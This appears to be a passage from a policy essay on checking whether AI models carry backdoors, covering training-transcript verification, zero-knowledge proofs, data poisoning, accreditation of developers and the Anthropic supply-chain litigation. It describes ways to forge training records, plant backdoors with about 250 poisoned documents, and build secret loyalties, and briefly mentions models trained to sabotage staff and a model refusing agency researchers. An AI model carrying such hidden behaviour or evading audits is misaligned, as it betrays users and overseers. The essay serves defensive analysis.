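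Rerunning every segment would take as much computation as the training, so the verifier reruns a random sample. If the developer altered one segment out of 1,000, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to rerun 950. Random checks work much better against widespread cheating. If the developer altered 50 of the 1,000 segments, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

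A developer can also invent a transcript that looks consistent. Other researchers soon found several ways to do this:

- **Convenient start.** The developer picks "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model.
- **Crafted data.** The developer makes or reorders training examples so that each step pushes the weights in the desired direction.
- **Gluing.** The developer joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another and hides what happened earlier in the second run.
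- **Interpolation.** The developer fills the jump between two runs with invented checkpoints, each a little further along a straight line from one to the other.

Choi and colleagues block the first two by taking away the developer's control over the random numbers. The seed has to be

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so the developer can't tailor an example to a particular moment in the run. This rule should also stop the random Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which a dishonest company follows the prescribed training exactly and tampers only with the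 random numbers.

To detect glued and invented checkpoints, Choi and colleagues make use of the fact that a model briefly remembers the text it has just seen. They score each training example d by

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts the text. In an honest run, the score for an example jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then slowly declines. Interpolated checkpoints don't show the jump. After a glued joint, the model has no memory of the data that it supposedly saw before. The test works with 1% of the data, and together with the seed check it costs about 1.3% of the original training, not counting any segments the verifier reruns.

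The memory test can't reveal extra data that the developer leaves out of the transcript, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and a rerun confirmed the problem. They concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet spot inserted backdoors. A very small direct change to the weights would also stay within the permitted error.

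Their tools don't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers, because the seed must be calculated from data that nobody has in advance. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning after the initial training, so even a complete transcript of the initial training would leave this later stage unchecked. The verifier also needs the developer's data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

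Foundry records contain data recorded by machines, and a chip buyer can rarely repeat a manufacturing step to check them. A verifier can repeat steps from a training transcript, so the transcript is stronger evidence than chip production data, at least for detecting large deviations.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could in principle let an auditor check a training run without seeing the developer's secrets. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. The checker doesn't repeat the calculation, and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. A developer could use such a proof to show that a given training procedure, run on a particular hidden dataset, produced a given set of weights.

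The obstacle is the time the developer needs to produce the proof. The best-known system for neural networks is Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with about 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15 minutes for the same system. Choi's GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps one after another, at 15 to 22 minutes each, would take about six to nine months, even for a model less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues needed about six seconds per step on the same kind of image model by repeating the training with rounding logs, but somebody had to trust the auditor.

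Liang and colleagues think proving a complete training run would take too much computation for language models, so they prove a test result instead. The developer first sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, so it can't swap them later. Only then does the auditor pick the test texts, so the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The developer then proves what score the hidden weights achieve. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the model's main operations. Checking it took less than half a second.

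This lets a company prove a claim about its model's quality while keeping the weights secret. It doesn't help someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because they can run the same test themselves. A model with a rarely triggered backdoor would probably also pass the test.

Other systems prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. This would stop a company from showing auditors one model and serving customers another. But, as with a slow chip that checks a fast one, the proof would be just as valid if a backdoor caused the answer. Judging the publisher's intentions would require knowing why the weights give that answer, which depends on how they were made.

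Special hardware is a faster alternative. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. Srivastava and colleagues note that using the protected area slows training, and that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. The user also has to trust the chip's designer and foundry, so hardware trojans are a risk here too.

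### An honest run on poisoned data

Even if all of these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that a publisher ran the declared code on the declared data. If the data contains the backdoor, the checker's rebuild will contain it too. Wheeler described the same limit for a trojan in the source code, but it is worse for models because nobody can read trillions of words of training data the way programmers review source code.

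An attacker may need very few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough, whatever the size of the model and the dataset. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. If so, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest dataset would have needed more than 10,000 for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

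The experiments show that attackers may not need more documents just because developers use more data, though they leave open whether 250 documents would be enough for the much larger commercial models or for every kind of payload. Each increase in the data also makes the poison harder to find.

A dataset of six trillion tokens contains six billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. If 250 of them are poisoned, an auditor who reads a million at random has about a 4% chance of seeing one, and may not recognise it. A program could search for unusual phrases that occur a few hundred times, but ordinary web text also contains many such phrases.

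A publisher could also leave the poisoned documents out of the declared data. In Choi's experiment, one segment had about 490 million tokens, and the smaller of the two undeclared additions was 5%, or about 25 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would be a hundredth of that addition. If the poisoning still worked with all of them in one segment, a verifier would have to pick that segment and notice a very small deviation.

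A dishonest publisher may be safer publishing the 250 poisoned documents openly. The training record would be true, every rerun would match, and if somebody found the documents, the publisher could say a stranger had put them on the web. A complete record therefore helps investigators find out how a backdoor got into a model, but it may not reveal who was responsible.

### Dividing the work

Split manufacturing was meant to keep the untrusted foundry from learning enough about a chip to place a useful trojan. One could try to divide the work of making a model in the same way, with one party supplying the data, another doing the main training and a third doing the fine-tuning.

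These parties don't need to know much to do harm. A foundry has to find a few particular cells among a million, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a data supplier can write documents that link a trigger to a payload without knowing how large the model will be or what else it will learn. Hiding the rest of the project from the supplier would therefore hardly help. Nor can the project be hidden from the company that does the main training, which has to process the data and hold the complete weights.

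Nor can an honest party at the end be relied on to clean up. *Malice in Agentland* found that a backdoor in a downloaded model survived fine-tuning on clean data. Dividing the work may therefore give attackers more chances. If each of three parties has an independent 10% probability of being malicious, and any of them can plant a backdoor alone, the probability that at least one is malicious is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

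Myst, a device that shares a key among several chips, keeps the key secret even if only one of the chips is uncompromised, whereas a model passed from one party to the next is safe only if every party is honest.

Dividing the work between organisations makes some checks easier. If an independent organisation chooses the data and publishes its hash before training starts, the trainer can't quietly replace the data and later claim to have used something else. The fine-tuner's changes are also easier to check if the user trusts the base model. Both checks are easier because there is a fixed reference to compare against, not because information is withheld from anyone.

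A more promising approach is to have several parties do the same training run. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a client could ask two competing training services to audit each other. With rounding logs, their weights should match exactly, and the first checkpoint that differs shows where to look for the cause. One honest auditor is enough to catch a trainer that departs from the agreed procedure. But the auditors have to use the same data as the trainer, so if the data is poisoned, they will all produce the same backdoor and their weights will still match.

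## Could model makers be accredited as chip makers were?

If inspection can't clear a finished model, and repeating its training reproduces any backdoor in the data, a buyer might choose the maker instead. The US Defense Department did this for custom chips with its Trusted Foundry program. The argument for a similar scheme for AI models has four premises:

1. Nobody can fully check a finished model.
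2. Vetting a developer's staff and sites makes a backdoor less likely.
3. The government can get developers to accept vetting.
4. The developers that accept it make models good enough for the work.

### Can buyers check the models themselves?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model, and the best public scanners miss some cruder backdoors. The US government has taken a similar view in court. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic's Claude models were a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors." The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

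Before the department puts a new version of Claude into use, the department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. The court noted that the government's record did not explain why these tests would miss a hidden bias. That is a fair point about biases, which tend to show up in many answers, but it doesn't extend to a backdoor with a four-token trigger, because the test prompts will almost certainly not contain the trigger.

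The first premise is therefore sound, and it applies to models from all developers, including accredited ones. It gives buyers a reason to look for other evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that vetting provides that evidence.

### What vetting can reach

Suppose n employees can each change the training data or the weights without anyone else's approval, and each has an independent probability q of being a saboteur. The probability that there is at least one saboteur among them is

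P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

For 500 employees and q = 1 in 10,000, P is about 4.9%. If background checks halve q, P falls to about 2.5%. If access controls instead limit access to 50 employees, P falls to about 0.5%. If every change needs approval from two people and the 500 employees work in 250 fixed pairs, the chance that any pair consists of two saboteurs is about one in 400,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that access controls, which a developer can introduce without the government, reduce the risk more than security clearances do.

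The calculation leaves out outsiders who could plant a backdoor through a model's training text. Adding a trojan at a foundry means altering the layout, the masks or the process, but a language model learns from text that strangers have written. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a backdoor from the staff and a 3% chance of one from outside text. Vetting that removes three quarters of the staff risk would reduce the total from about 7% to 4%. Investigators can't vet everyone who writes on the web, so vetting covers less of the risk for models than for chips.

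Anthropic has already been through much of what a chip maker goes through to be accredited. The Defense Department vetted it for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects. Like Trusted Foundry accreditation, such a clearance is better evidence that a company can keep secrets than that its products are unaltered.

### Would developers accept it?

The armed forces had little influence over foundries because they ordered so few chips. They should find it easier to influence model developers, because copying a model costs almost nothing and a small customer doesn't need its own production line. Anthropic made special versions of Claude for national security users, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million.

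Developers have also welcomed some outside scrutiny. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the framework in President Trump's June 2026 executive order as voluntary and centred on cybersecurity and national security. Under the order, the government asks developers for access to advanced models a month before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

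Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared this to aircraft inspection. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. A test for loss of control might happen to expose a backdoor, but the four areas do not include behaviour that a developer deliberately hid in a model.

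Several further measures followed or are due to take effect:

| Measure | What it provides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Outside evaluators embedded in the companies | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at six technology companies | No |
| California's AB 1405 | A registry of AI auditors | A state measure |
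| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits of developers from 2028 | A state measure |

None of these appears to require anyone to look for implanted behaviour. A registry helps a company find an auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor should test. An auditor of internal controls can check whether a developer follows its own rules for changing a model. This makes sabotage by one employee harder, but the auditor doesn't examine the model itself.

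Embedded evaluators come closest to what a trusted foundry scheme would need, because they work where the model is made. They could compare the declared training data with the data the company used, and trace who approved each change. Their value depends on how much they are allowed to see. In Anthropic's 2025 blind audit, only the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

Developers can easily abandon voluntary promises that become expensive, and the government has limited power to force them to accept more. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the government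 later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban. The third premise therefore holds for developers that want government work or a good reputation, but is weaker for those that want neither.

### Are the vetted models good enough?

The main trusted foundry fell several generations behind the most advanced chip makers, but so far the government has had access to some of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities." Even after he declared Anthropic a risk, officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

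A foundry may run the same process for decades, but developers replace their models within months, so 18 months of vetting is practical for a company but not for each model. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which gives a saboteur another opportunity. Accreditation would therefore have to cover how the company trains models, on the assumption that it trains the next one the same way.

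So the fourth premise is true for now, at least for buyers in the United States. But a model must also do the work its buyer asks for, and the Defense Department and Anthropic fell out over this.

### Supply-chain law written for equipment

Congress has begun to apply supply-chain rules to AI. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Department of Defense to exclude models made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It also calls for security rules for AI suppliers that address data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. Excluding a developer by name or nationality is easier than accrediting one, since nobody has to find a fault in its models.

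The department used two older laws against Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the department had asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which he formally did on March 3.

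| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Decision | California district court set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on September 25, 2026 |

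Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that a global technology industry would leave military systems open to attack. The department's 2012 instruction, which also requires accredited suppliers for custom military chips, described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The California court concluded that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

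The government's account of the danger also changed. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk of updates, and the government eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. That left the risk that the maker could hide something before delivery, which a chip buyer also faces with a foundry. The court found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic of this. It also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

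The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (myMotherLode). The dissenting judge thought this law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

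Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The California court described what appear to be the same incidents as less serious. In its account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had asked about a use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

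The department has a reasonable point about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could cost lives, even if its developer has published the restriction. But this danger is different from a backdoor. Most large developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover nearly all large developers. The definition also doesn't help a buyer tell an honest developer from a dishonest one. Neither decision rests on evidence that anyone had found a backdoor in Claude.

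Laws about equipment also fit poorly when the product is a tool for making other products. A language model that writes code could insert trojans into it, much as Thompson's compiler did. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This was a large gap if the government feared hidden sabotage. The order under the 2018 law is broader in this respect, since it lets the department bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it.

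On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive panel decisions in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but the Defense Department can continue to exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law.

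### Secret loyalties

Security clearances are good at identifying people whom a foreign government might recruit or blackmail, but they are less useful against a developer's own leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people at an AI company or in government could build secret loyalties into models that the armed forces later adopt. A secret loyalty is hidden behaviour that makes a model serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its user. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps to train.

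An executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty might have no debts or foreign contacts for investigators to find. Requiring two people to approve every change wouldn't help much either, since the executive could choose both of them. Stricter vetting of factory workers would have made no difference at Crypto AG, because the owners themselves wanted its cipher machines weakened. No secret loyalty in a released model has been publicly confirmed. But the models that Anthropic trained to sabotage its own staff show that a model can learn to treat people differently according to who they are.

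The best reply is that a conspiracy needs helpers, and helpers talk. If k people have to know about the plan and each has an independent probability r of reporting it, it stays secret with probability

(1 − r)^k

If each person has a 20% chance of revealing the secret (r = 20%), ten people would keep it about 11% of the time, but two people would keep it 64% of the time. Embedded evaluators could raise r by giving a worried employee someone to talk to outside the chain of command. But automation may lower k, the number of people a conspirator needs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

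Someone would also have to vet the government, because officials could use accreditation to reward political allies or might want models that are secretly loyal to them. The two courts disagree about whether officials misused their power in a similar way against Anthropic. The California court viewed the government's actions as punishment for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that the order under the 2018 law had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Either way, a company that had passed 18 months of vetting lost the department's trust during a contract negotiation. An accrediting body independent of both the buyer and the developer would be less vulnerable to such pressure, though whoever appointed its members might still influence it.

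### Publishers outside the buyer's jurisdiction

An accreditor has to enter a developer's premises, investigate its staff and be able to punish it for lying. American officials could do all of this with GlobalFoundries, although it was foreign-owned, because the trusted plants were in the United States. They can't do it with a publisher in China, whose government might order it to cooperate secretly with an intelligence service. Such a publisher also has little reason to seek accreditation, because people can download its models without American officials' approval. If a model is uploaded under a false name, officials don't know whom to investigate.

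Accrediting a domestic company that fine-tunes a foreign model would solve only part of the problem. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, so the company could vouch for its own changes but not for the original model. A buyer that can't vet the publisher can still train its own model or limit the data and systems that the publisher's model can access.
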